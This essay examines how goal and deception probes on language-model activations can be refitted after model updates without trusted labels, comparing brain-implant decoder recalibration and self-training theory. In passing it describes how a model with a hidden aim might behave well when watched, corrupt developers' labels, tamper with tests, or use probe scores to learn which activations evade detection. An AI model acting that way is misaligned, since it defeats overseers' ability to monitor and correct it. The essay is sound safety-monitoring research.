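# Recalibrating goal probes without ground-truth labels of an AI system's intentions

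## What a goal probe reads and why it must be refitted

A goal probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text and predicts what the model is aiming at, or whether its developers would reject that aim. AI safety researchers want such probes because a model with an unwanted goal might behave well whenever it is being watched, so its behaviour would not reveal the goal. Developers keep training their models, and each round of training changes the internal numbers, so a probe fitted to one saved version of a model (a checkpoint) may misread the next. Refitting the probe requires examples with trusted labels of what the changed model wants, and nobody has those. Brain implants that decode a user's intended movement have the same problem, but their engineers can refit the decoder by knowing or inferring the user's target. Developers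 can't do this for a goal probe, because the model's goal is what the probe is meant to identify.

### The linear probe and its metrics

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. These numbers are the activations. Call the list at one chosen layer and token h. A linear probe has one weight for each number in h, which together make up w, and a constant b. Its score is

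w·h + b

The probe multiplies each activation in h by its weight in w, adds up the products, and adds b to get a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the probe flags the text. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

To find w and b, researchers run the model over texts whose labels they already know, store the activations, and use a standard procedure such as logistic regression to choose the weights that best separate the two groups. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers trained linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a brain was representing. For language models, it gives the example of Bürger and colleagues (2024), who trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Those labels are easy to get because the truth of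 a statement such as "Paris is in France" does not depend on the model.

A small example shows how people grade a probe. Suppose five deceptive texts get scores of 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, while five honest texts get 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. If the probe flags every score of 5 or higher, it flags four of the five deceptive texts, a true-positive rate of 80%, and one of the five honest texts, a false-positive rate of 20%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random deceptive text scores higher than a random honest one. The deceptive text scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

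| | Threshold 5 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 5, every score up by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the last column, an update has raised all ten scores by the same amount. The ranking is unchanged, but the probe now flags three in five honest texts. This happens to real probes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a false-positive rate that rose from 1.01% to 15.12% with hardly any change in AUROC.

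AUROC can overstate how useful a probe is, even when no update has happened. An operator who monitors a lot of traffic can tolerate very few false alarms, so the threshold has to be set so high that the probe misses many of the cases it ranks correctly. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for its falsification probe. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the trajectories that contain falsification, and at 1% it catches 18.9%.

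### Stand-ins for goals

Few tested probes read a goal directly. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way to diagnose what information a frozen model holds and where, and researchers later adapted it to monitor safety concerns such as high-stakes interactions, deceptive intent and misuse. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misaligned behaviour into 18 indicators and detects them with linear probes, with an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks unlike the training data. Other probes read whether a prompt is harmful, which describes the user's request more than the model.

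All of these are stand-ins. The case for a deception probe, for instance, is that a model with an aim its developers would reject will eventually have to mislead someone, and the probe can catch it then. That is plausible, but it means the probe targets a symptom of the aim, and the symptom takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a standard pair of contrasting instructions did poorly across a range of deception datasets, and that the datasets contain different kinds of deception. The *AgentDecept* figures come from the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that a Gemini model had produced, so whatever that probe detects is not an aim of the model whose activations it reads.

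The choice of stand-in mostly depends on which labels are available. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes on falsehoods and sabotage, avoids "deception" in its labels because the word usually involves an agent's intent, which is hard to establish. Another method is to instruct the model to behave in a certain way. In an experiment by Long and colleagues (2025), which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reuses, the prompt tells the model to answer truthfully, deceptively or neutrally, and the probe learns to predict the output that the instruction calls for. The label is then certain, but it describes the instruction, which the model is obeying when it lies.

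*Goal-Drift Probes*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, comes nearer to a goal with the same kind of label. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, works through household chores in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, and linear probes decode from its activations which task it is on. They reach a balanced accuracy of 83.4%, meaning accuracy averaged over the tasks so that common ones do not dominate. Other probes predict three steps ahead that the attempt will fail, with an AUROC of 0.989. (The "drift" in the title is an agent losing track of its objective in the middle of a job. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, use the phrase in much the same way, for an agent's departure from its original objective over time. Drift between checkpoints is a different matter: there the model's weights have changed.)

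The label for an assigned task comes from the experimenter, who chooses the task and records it before the agent acts. That record is correct regardless of what happens inside the agent, so it does not establish what the agent intends. An agent that intended to do something else would still have to keep track of its assignment, and a task probe could still decode that assignment correctly.

Plans can also be labelled, by waiting to see what the agent does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) fitted probes to predict an agent's moves in a navigation task, using the moves it later made as labels. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, but got all of the next seven moves right only 3.8% of the time. This kind of labelling doesn't work for an aim that a model is holding back for a better occasion, because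 the model has not yet acted on it.

### Why a model's own aim has no label

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding the concept "earthquake" in a system's activations does not reveal the system's attitude, such as whether it believes an earthquake has happened or wants one. Training a probe requires ground truth, which Chalmers notes is available in artificial domains such as the board game Othello, where a researcher can check whether there is a black tile on a given square. He sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about them.

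Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that watching the model closely enough would provide that information. They argue that anyone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. We can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because its desires (food, escape, a mate) are safe to guess, but a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. In one of their examples, from the model honesty benchmark MASK, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of an incident at a secure facility and is being questioned by the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that every document is safe, and describes its own upright posture as it does so. MASK's procedure counts this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model is writing fiction and that nobody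 is being misled.

They also raise a worse possibility, that several different sets of beliefs and goals might predict a model's behaviour equally well, with no further fact about which set it really has. In that case the missing label would not exist. This seems less damaging for coarse questions than for fine ones. Whether a model would work against its developers given a safe opportunity affects what it does in at least some situations, even if the exact content of its aim stays vague. But developers cannot easily stage those situations, and a capable model may recognise the staging.

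The closest thing to a direct reading is GoalScope, which Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) built for a coding model in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. Their prompts list two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and the model implements them in order. The researchers found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one) whose output encodes the coming sub-task. They add that output to a separate run of the same model, which has no other information about the original prompt, and ask it to name the current operation. Three tokens before the code for a sub-task begins, the answer matches what the model goes on to write more than 90% of the time. Transplanting the encoding into a half-finished program in another language usually makes the model carry out the same operation there, which is good evidence that the encoding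 influences what the model does and doesn't merely correlate with it. However, the correct labels for these tests came from the prompt, which listed the sub-tasks.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried GoalScope on a model that had become broadly misaligned through further training on risky financial advice. The readouts differed from those of the original model, in one case describing drastic action where the original's were milder. They compared only examples and did not measure accuracy, and it is hard to see what the readouts could be scored against.

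### Three things an update can change

A simple example is a model with only two activations and a probe for the aim of concealing information from the user. The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is just the first activation, and its threshold is 3. Before an update, a prompt produces h = (4, 1), so the score is 4 and the probe flags it. After the update, the same prompt produces h = (1, 4), so the score is 1 and the probe doesn't flag it. At least three things could explain the difference.

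The coordinates may have changed. Training has swapped the two activations, for this prompt and every other, and the later computation has adjusted to match, so that the model does just what it did before. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that something like this is the only freedom available at the final layer: under standard conditions, if two models give identical output scores for every input, their final activations differ by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. So if the new activations are h′ = Ah + c, there is a translated probe that gives every text its old score:

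w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and b′ = b − w′·c

In the example, w′ is (0, 1), the score is again 4, and the aim was present throughout. The uniform rise of 3 in the table above could be a change of this sort. If it is a pure shift, moving the threshold is enough to repair it. Real updates alter behaviour, so the exact theorem does not cover them, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree.

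Alternatively, the link between the direction and the property may have broken. Suppose the first activation tracks evasive wording. Concealment and evasive wording went together in the examples used to fit the probe, so the fit put all its weight on that activation. The updated model conceals just as much as before, but in a frank and friendly tone. Translating coordinates does not help, because the first activation still measures evasive wording. The probe needs new weights, and fitting them requires someone to know which of the new texts are concealments. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly found a direction that separates deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations and looked for another. They counted from 20 such directions in one model to nearly 100 in others. This is a reason to expect such breaks, since nothing guarantees that further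 training will preserve the one direction a probe uses.

Or the goal may have changed. In that case, the score fell because the model no longer aims to conceal anything, and the old probe's reading is correct.

Recalibration should correct for the change of coordinates and the broken link while still detecting the change of goal. But each of the three can produce the same score of 1, and a real update may involve all of them at once. Adjusting the probe until the prompt scores 4 again repairs the probe if the model still conceals. If the model has stopped, the same adjustment trains the probe to report an aim that is gone. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the update gives the model a bad aim on prompts where it used to have none, and the engineer refits the probe with those prompts still marked "harmless", the refit trains the probe to miss the new aim.

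The easiest way to refit a probe is to run the old texts through the new checkpoint and keep their old labels. This is sound for statements about geography, because training the model doesn't change whether they are true. It is also sound for the identity of an assigned task, which stays in the prompt. For the model's own aims, the old labels hold only if each prompt still evokes the same aim as before, and an engineer who already knew that would have little need for the probe. To judge any substitute for the missing labels, we need to know where its labels come from and what must stay fixed for them to be valid.

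## Cursor implants that infer the user's target

A cursor implant records from the motor cortex of a paralysed person who is trying to move a hand, and a decoder turns the firing rates into a velocity for a cursor on a screen. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with T5, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. He had two arrays of 96 electrodes each in the area that controls the hand. Every 20 milliseconds, his decoder computed a horizontal and a vertical velocity from the 192 firing rates, each in the same way as a linear probe computes a score from activations.

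### How the recordings drift

Arrays shift in the tissue and degrade, and the nerve cells change. Wilson and colleagues compared 73 of T5's sessions, spread over five years, and separated two effects. An electrode's average firing rate can rise or fall while its response to direction stays the same, which adds a constant push to the cursor. Its preferred direction can also turn, so that an electrode that once recorded the most firing for movements to the right now records the most for movements up and to the right.

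The push on the cursor and the difference between decoders' weights both grow quickly. When a decoder was used one to two weeks after it was fitted, the median push was 0.79 times as strong as the signal from T5's greatest effort, which makes control almost impossible. The typical angle between the weights of two decoders was 41° when both came from the same session and 71° when they came from sessions one to two weeks apart.

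An engineer can remove the constant push without labels by subtracting the new average. R² measures the share of the variation in the intended movement that the decoder accounts for, and it is negative when a constant guess would do better. In one pair of sessions, the subtraction raised R² from −0.21 to 0.23. In another pair, the preferred directions had turned, and R² was still about −0.02 after the subtraction, while a decoder refitted on labelled data reached 0.53. A constant push is like a uniform rise in a probe's scores, but a turned preferred direction requires new weights, which can't be fitted without labels.

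### Labels from a target the engineer knows

The standard way to get labels is to show the user a target and ask them to move the cursor towards it. At each moment, the label is the arrow from the cursor to the target. The engineer can trust this label because the user has every reason to follow the instruction, but the user can't do anything else with the device in the meantime.

ReFIT also starts from a known target. Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, developed it with two rhesus monkeys. A monkey first moves the cursor with its arm, and the engineers fit an initial decoder to the arm movements. (Letting the monkey watch a cursor that moves by itself works about as well, which matters for people who can't move an arm.) The monkey then drives the cursor through that decoder. The velocities from this run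 contain the decoder's mistakes, so the engineers correct the velocities before fitting a new decoder to them. They rotate each velocity to point at the target, and set it to zero while the cursor is on the target, because the monkey has to hold the cursor still there for half a second to earn its reward.

If the target is directly to the right and the initial decoder produced a velocity of 3 to the right and 4 upwards (a speed of 5), the corrected label is 5 to the right and 0 upwards.

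Gilja and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the monkey's intentions. They hypothesised that it wanted to go straight to the target, which is also a good way to collect rewards, and the results suggest they were right. The monkeys reached targets at 75–85% of the speed of their own arms, and at least twice as fast as with the standard decoder of the time, though part of the gain came from a separate change that removes the influence of the cursor's position on the firing rates. Performance held up over 280 days of experiments, spread over 29 months for one monkey and 16 for the other. The engineers trained a new decoder on each of those days, so this is evidence that the labelling procedure is reliable, not that any one decoder lasts. In *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis*, Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues (2015) adapted the system for two people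 with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis.

One of the monkeys also did a maze task, in which it had to steer around a barrier. The straight-line assumption would have produced wrong labels there, but the engineers had fitted the decoder on ordinary reaches. Using that decoder, the monkey succeeded on 75% of maze trials, compared with 77% using its arm. So the assumption about intent only has to be true while the engineers collect labels.

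### Labels from what the user does next

In everyday use, nobody tells the engineer where the user is trying to move the cursor. Retrospective target inference, which Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues introduced in *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface* (2015), waits until the user selects something and then treats the preceding movement as aimed at it. In the version that Wilson and colleagues implemented, the software labels every moment in a window before each selection with the cursor's position at the selection. Moments already labeled from an earlier selection keep that label. The software then discards moments when the cursor was very close to the target, about to select it, or not getting closer to it. The engineers refit the decoder to the rest. Discarding the moments without progress removes some when the user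 wanted something else, but presumably also some when the decoder was wrong, which are the most important ones to include in a refit.

Jarosiewicz and colleagues report that with this method, people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) could point and click at their own pace for hours to days. A follow-up, *Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain–computer interfaces*, extended the labeling to the decoder that detects clicks. According to Wilson and colleagues, it gave one participant stable control over 30 days.

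Their own method, PRI-T (probabilistic retrospective inference of targets), can work without selections. It treats the target as the unseen state in a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring a sequence of such states from noisy observations.

1. Divide the screen into 20 × 20 squares, any of which could be the target, and start with equal probabilities for all 400.
2. From one 20-millisecond step to the next, let the target stay where it is with probability 0.999, and otherwise jump to any of the other 399 squares with equal probability.
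3. For each square, calculate how likely the cursor's current heading would be if that square were the target. Headings straight at the square are the most likely. The preference is strong when the square is far away and almost vanishes when it is near, because close to a target a small movement changes the angle a lot.
4. Combine these over the whole recording to find the most likely sequence of targets, and also the probability p of the likeliest square at each moment.
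5. Label each moment with the arrow from the cursor to the inferred target, and refit the decoder with weight p² on that moment. A moment with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with p = 0.3 gets 0.09.

T5 used PRI-T live for a month. The engineers trained a decoder with known targets on day 0, then updated its weights using only inferred targets until day 28. The updated decoder consistently did better than a frozen decoder with the constant push removed, and better than a method that aligns the recordings of different days. The frozen decoder needed an average of 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.61 on day 28, so some of the drift had apparently reversed by itself. The procedure still used one label. Each day began with 30 seconds in which T5 was told to relax, so the engineers knew he wanted no movement and set the decoder's constant to keep the cursor still.

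Longer runs have only been simulated. After 60 simulated days with daily refits, reaching a target took 1.50 seconds on average with PRI-T, 1.78 with retrospective target inference and 1.54 with true labels. These differences are not statistically significant. With the frozen decoder, it took 9.57 seconds. When PRI-T was instead used only once, to adapt the first day's decoder directly to the last day's recordings, it took 7.91 seconds, so PRI-T works much better when each refit has only a small change to repair. But the simulated user pushes towards the target at every step, as the labelling rules assume, so these figures are weak evidence about users who behave differently.

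Wilson and colleagues also found that PRI-T failed completely on recordings of past sessions once the brain's tuning had turned by roughly 90°, yet in live simulation both target-inference methods could start from a decoder that was 70° off and remove most of the error. They attribute the difference to the live user, who sees the cursor going the wrong way and steers it back. Even with a bad decoder, the cursor then ends up at the target, so the target can be inferred from its path. In a recording, the user was correcting the old decoder's mistakes, and those corrections don't help repair the new decoder.

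### Class averages from known proportions

A different approach avoids guessing individual labels. Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Label Proportions in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, used it with a speller that reads brain activity through a cap of electrodes instead of an implant. The screen lights up groups of symbols in turn while the user attends to one letter. A flash is a target if its group includes that letter, and the brain responds differently to targets than to other flashes.

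The researchers designed two kinds of sequence. In one, 3 of every 8 flashes are targets. In the other, 2 of every 18 are. These shares hold whichever letter the user wants, so nobody has to know the letter. Call the average response to targets T, the average response to non-targets N, and the averages over each kind of sequence m₁ and m₂. Then

m₁ = (3/8)T + (5/8)N

m₂ = (2/18)T + (16/18)N

The computer can measure m₁ and m₂ without any labels. Suppose they are 4.375 and 2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m₁ − m₂ = (19/72)(T − N), so T − N = 2.375 × 72/19 = 9. Putting this into the second equation gives N = 2 − (2/18) × 9 = 1, so T = 10. The real calculation does the same for 174 features of the brain response. The two averages, together with how the features vary overall, are enough to fit a linear classifier without labelling any flash.

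Given enough data, this is guaranteed to find the right averages, as long as the response to a target is the same in both kinds of sequence. To make that true, Hübner and colleagues mixed the two kinds at random and added ten blank symbols so that every flash lit up the same number of symbols, since brighter flashes evoke different responses. They then tested each participant for remaining differences, separately for targets and non-targets, and found one significant difference in 26 tests. The method also amplifies noise. Solving for T gives 3.37m₁ − 2.37m₂, so an error of 1 in m₁ becomes an error of 3.37 in T, and the amplification grows as the two shares get closer to each other.

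Thirteen participants each spelled a 63-character sentence three times, with the classifier starting from scratch each time. It got 84.5% of characters right, compared with about 3% for guessing. After about the first seven characters, which took three minutes, it got 90.2% right. One participant did badly because their target response was weak. When the researchers re-decoded each sentence with the classifier as it stood at the end of that sentence, 10 of the 13 participants had at most one error.

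To use this on a language model, a developer would need two sets of prompts in which the model has the unwanted aim in different, known proportions. Developers can control how many prompts offer an opportunity to deceive, but not on how many the model intends to deceive. The equations also return two averages whether or not the model has the aim. If it has no such aim on any prompt, but a developer puts in the shares above, any ordinary difference between the two sets of prompts comes out about 3.8 times as large (72/19) and looks like evidence of the aim.

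### Searching for the target that fits

*Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) also drops the short list of symbols. Its method, CURSOR, looks for a face that a person has in mind and does not move a cursor. An image generator represents every face as a list of 512 numbers, so the distance between any two faces can be calculated. The method assumes that the brain's response to a face on the screen depends on how far that face is from the target.

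The algorithm calculates a candidate face's distance from every face the participant saw. It then fits one regression that predicts those distances from the brain responses, and another with the responses shuffled among the faces. The candidate's score is the error with shuffled responses divided by the error with real ones. The shuffled comparison is needed because a candidate that is far from everything has nearly equal distances to all the faces, which a regression can predict well even from shuffled responses. The true target should get the highest score because it is the face the responses were about.

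The data consisted of 9,234 pairs of a face and a brain response, collected from 29 participants. Among 60 candidates, the true target ranked between sixth and seventh on average, compared with about thirtieth for guessing. A free search in a simplified version of the face space ended 0.93 from the target on average. People in a separate study could not tell faces apart at distances of up to 1.6.

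This is less like mind-reading than it sounds, because the experimenters had shown each participant the target face and asked them to count silently how often it appeared. To combine the data from several target faces into one large dataset per participant, Grizou and colleagues replaced the faces participants had seen with newly generated ones, each as far from a single new target as the original had been from the old one. The algorithm never received a label, but the researchers used the true distances to prepare its data. They did not test the algorithm in real time.

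Applying the same recipe to a language model might miss a hidden aim. The recipe would be to take a candidate aim, score how far each event in a transcript advances it, and check whether the model's activations predict those scores. The counting instruction made the brain responses mostly about one face, but a model's activations also carry its assigned task and the user's wishes, and either might well outscore the hidden aim.

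### What the user contributes

These methods work because the person at the other end helps, in up to four ways.

| | Wants the decoder to work | Known set of targets | Selection reveals the aim | Corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFIT | Yes | One, chosen by the engineer | Not needed | Helps |
| Retrospective target inference | Yes | Any point on the screen | Needed | Needed |
| PRI-T | Yes | 400 squares | Optional | Needed after large drift |
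| Label proportions | Must attend to the letter | 32 symbols | Not needed | Not needed |
| CURSOR | Must attend to the face | Any face from one generator | Not needed | Not needed |

Cooperation is probably the hardest of these to replace. Smith and colleagues argued that we can interpret an animal because we can safely guess its desires. In ReFIT, for example, the experimenters created the desire themselves by rewarding the animal with a drink. Developers also reward a model in training, but they need the probe to find out whether the model has come to want what they rewarded. If a model has an aim its developers would reject and knows how they produce their labels, it has a reason to make those labels wrong. A model that knows nothing about the probe won't sabotage anything, but its developers still lack a rule as simple as "it wants to go straight to the target".

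The cursor labels also cover only where the user is trying to move, not why. Suppose T5 wanted to hide his real choice and clicked on a decoy. Retrospective target inference would label the movement as aimed at the decoy, and the label would be correct, because his motor cortex was steering the cursor there. In a language model, the nearest equivalent of the cursor's target is the step the model is working on. The navigation probes in the previous section applied more or less the same method to a model, using an agent's later moves as labels for its earlier activations. If a model does good work only in order to be deployed, this kind of labelling would correctly identify the work but not the reason for it.

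Needing a known set of targets is less of a problem for a yes-or-no question such as "Does the model aim to conceal this?", because a developer can list both answers. For the open question of what a model wants, someone has to draw up the list, and the method will assign any missing aim to whichever entry fits best. Wilson and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they tested PRI-T on recordings of a second participant, T11, who was writing emails and browsing the web. At times he wasn't steering towards anything, but none of the 400 squares represents having no target. They had to scale the labels by the cursor's speed to give those periods less weight, which greatly improved the results.

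T5 took a few seconds over each target, so a four-minute block gives dozens of labelled movements. A model that is waiting for a good opportunity might reveal its aim only once, long after the activations in question, by doing what the developers built the probe to prevent. Shorter-lived aims are more promising. A coding agent that tampers with a test to pass it does so within the same job, and a developer who finds the tampering can go back and label the earlier steps. But developers get these labels only while the model keeps acting. When Wilson and colleagues weakened the simulated brain signals, retrospective target inference broke down because the user completed fewer selections and the labels ran out. A model that became more careful about acting on a bad aim would cut off the labels in the same way.

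A language model normally doesn't see a probe's score and has no reason to correct a wrong one. Recalibrating a probe therefore resembles the test on old recordings, where target inference worked after small changes and failed after large ones. Refitting after every small update should help, as daily refits did for the implant. However, the implant user's corrections also remove errors left over from earlier refits, and a probe has no such source of correction. Developers could supply one by showing the model its score, but a model trying to hide its aim would use that feedback to learn which activations escape detection.

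## Retraining a decoder on its own output

Cursor implants can get their labels from what the user does with the cursor. A handwriting implant has another source, because its output is English text and most strings of letters are not English. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) used this in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* to keep a decoder accurate for more than a year without stopping to collect labels. Their method, continual online recalibration with pseudo-labels (CORP), retrains the decoder on labels that it produced itself, with or without correction.

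### A handwriting decoder with a corrector

The participant was again T5, who tried to handwrite sentences one letter at a time while the arrays recorded from his motor cortex. After each sentence, CORP ran the following loop.

1. Decode. A neural network turns the recording into probabilities for 31 characters (the letters and some punctuation).
2. Correct. A small language model with a vocabulary of 130,000 words looks for likely word sequences that fit those probabilities, and a larger one, GPT2-XL, picks the best of the leading candidates. The chosen sentence appears on the screen and becomes the pseudo-label.
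3. Augment. The software mixes the new sentence with stored recordings from earlier days, adds random noise to the recordings and shifts their averages by random amounts. A single sentence is far too little data to train on by itself.
4. Update. The software trains the network to produce the pseudo-labels until the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits them, falls below a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, the network starts to learn the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

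The update took about 9 seconds, while T5 needed about 36 to write a sentence.

T5 used the system in 15 sessions over 403 days. CORP got 93.84% of words right on average, while a frozen copy of the original decoder, tested in the same sessions, got 73.49% right. T5 was copying sentences from a screen, so the researchers could check every word, but CORP never used the true sentences. In a later re-analysis of recordings from days 28 to 228, the word error rate was 23.15% without recalibration, 3.68% with CORP and 2.05% when the researchers recalibrated on the true sentences. The pseudo-labels therefore produced about 92% of the improvement that the true sentences did.

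Suppose T5 writes "sat" and the decoder gives the last letter a probability of 0.5 of being "r" and 0.4 of being "t". The language model gives "sat" at least a hundred times the probability of "sar", so the corrected label is "t", and training on it moves the decoder in the right direction. Without the language model, the label would be "r", and training would make the decoder more confident in its mistake. The information that "sar" is not a word comes from a large body of English text and isn't in T5's recordings, however many there are.

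Fan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the loop. With the full loop, the network got 4.80% of characters wrong before any correction. Without the added noise it got 5.87% wrong, and without the stored recordings 6.42%. When the researchers removed the language model and used the network's raw output as labels, it got 19.22% wrong.

CORP still needs a decoder that starts out mostly right. When the researchers corrupted random letters in the true sentences and recalibrated on the result, the decoder's error rose almost in proportion to the corruption. The language model also biases the corrections towards ordinary English. This suits most sentences, but the system might keep replacing a user's unusual surname with a common word and then train the decoder to produce that word.

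### A probe without a corrector

If we take the language model away, what remains is self-training. The old classifier labels the new data and engineers fit a new classifier to those labels. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the step as

hₜ = the classifier f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), hₜ₋₁(x))

where the sum runs over the new unlabelled items x, hₜ₋₁ is the previous classifier and ℓ measures disagreement. The true label does not appear anywhere.

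A goal probe refitted in this way can get worse even if the model it monitors never changes. Suppose one item in a hundred is bad, and scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless items and 3 for bad ones. With a threshold of 1.645, the probe flags 5% of harmless items and 91% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 items, that means 495 false alarms and about 91 correct flags, so only about 16% of flagged items are bad.

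An engineer now recalibrates by treating the flags as labels and setting the threshold halfway between the average flagged score and the average unflagged score. The flagged items are mostly harmless ones that happened to score high, so their average is only 2.24, well below the true average of 3 for bad items. The unflagged average is −0.11, so the new threshold is (2.24 − 0.11)/2 = 1.06. At this threshold, more harmless items are flagged, which lowers the flagged average further at the next refit.

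| Refits | Threshold | Harmless items flagged | Bad items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 14% | 97% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 24% | 99% | 4% |
| Many | 0.06 | 48% | Over 99% | 2% |

The AUROC stays at 0.98 throughout, because only the threshold moves. Confirmation drift is this growth in a probe's errors when it is repeatedly refitted on its own predictions. The rule would work if half of all items were bad, moving the threshold from 1.645 to 1.56 and then towards 1.5, the best threshold in that case. It fails here because bad items are rare, as they presumably would be in a model that anyone was willing to deploy.

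### When self-training follows a gradual change

Self-training can succeed despite this because unlabelled data still have structure. If two classes form separate clusters that move a little at a time, the old boundary still falls in the gap between them after each move, and refitting can recentre it. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) worked out when this holds for linear classifiers, the type used for most goal probes.

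Their conditions require that, at every step, some linear classifier separates the two classes well, with a margin γ between the boundary and the nearest items. Within each class, the items may move by at most ρ per step, where ρ is smaller than γ. Each class's share of the data must stay the same. The fit must limit the size of the weights, because otherwise the classifier can fit its own labels perfectly by keeping the same boundary and scaling up its scores. The labels must also be hard ("bad" or "harmless") rather than probabilities, because a probe already fits its own probabilities as well as possible, so training on them would not move it.

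Under these conditions, each refit satisfies

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρ/γ) × old loss + best possible loss + sampling error

where the loss counts 1 for an item far on the wrong side and a fraction for an item that is too close to the boundary. Suppose items move by half the margin at each update. The factor is then 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. If the old loss and the best possible loss are both 1% and data are unlimited, the guarantee is 5% after one update, 21% after two and 85% after three, and after the fourth it exceeds 100% and says nothing. This is a worst case, but Kumar and colleagues also constructed data on which the loss really does grow exponentially. They showed too that when the data do not change at all, self-training can double the loss, while a frozen classifier would have been fine.

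A more encouraging theorem covers two round Gaussian clusters placed symmetrically about zero. With unlimited data and a good starting classifier, self-training ends with the best possible classifier, however many small steps there are. The worked example above is also Gaussian, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because its probe has a threshold that can be wrong. In the theorem's setting, the boundary always passes through zero, halfway between the clusters.

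In the experiments, self-training through gradual shifts raised accuracy far more than self-training directly on the most shifted data. A network trained on upright handwritten digits got 31.9% right on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-training directly on the rotated digits raised this to only 33.0%, while self-training through the intermediate angles raised it to 87.9%. On school portraits, where the task was to classify gender and the styles changed over decades, accuracy was 75.3% without self-training, 76.9% with direct self-training and 83.8% with gradual self-training.

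Another version of the digits experiment replaced a further twentieth of the upright digits at each step with digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The data as a whole changed as slowly as when the digits turned gradually, but step-by-step self-training classified only 33.5% of the digits correctly. This matters for goal probes because an update to a language model might be more like the replacement than the gradual rotation. Fine-tuning on a narrow task could leave the activations for most prompts nearly unchanged and change them radically for a few. Saving checkpoints more often helps only if the activations for each prompt move in small steps.

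Of the three changes that an update can make, self-training best handles a slow change of coordinates. If the link between a direction and the property breaks, self-training will keep following the same cluster as before, such as evasive wording, whether or not that cluster still contains the concealments. A change in the model's goals also changes the share of bad items, which breaks one of the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory is least useful for the change that developers most want to detect.

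### Confirmation bias and collapse

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in image classifiers trained with few labels. It uses "confirmation bias" to mean a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. With 500 labelled images of ten kinds of object and many more unlabelled ones, plain pseudo-labelling left an error of 52.44%. The network also became more certain of its wrong predictions during training, so its confidence was a poor guide to which labels to trust.

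The error fell to 13.68% when training blended pairs of images and their labels, which makes the network less confident, and included at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100. With 4,000 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling had an error of only 11.40%, so the damage depends heavily on how good the first labels are.

Arazo and colleagues got better results with soft labels (probabilities) than with hard ones, but they also added a separate term to the training loss that pushes each prediction towards a single class. Training could therefore change their network even with soft labels, so their result conflicts less with Kumar and colleagues' than it seems to.

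A longer-running version of the problem appears in test-time adaptation, where a classifier keeps updating itself on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) first simulated it with a classifier much like the probe above, using two equally common classes that followed N(0,1) and N(2,1). At every step, the simulation flipped 10% of the correct positive pseudo-labels to negative. The classifier's estimate of the negative class gradually spread over the positive class, until the classifier labelled everything negative. Without the flips, it stayed accurate.

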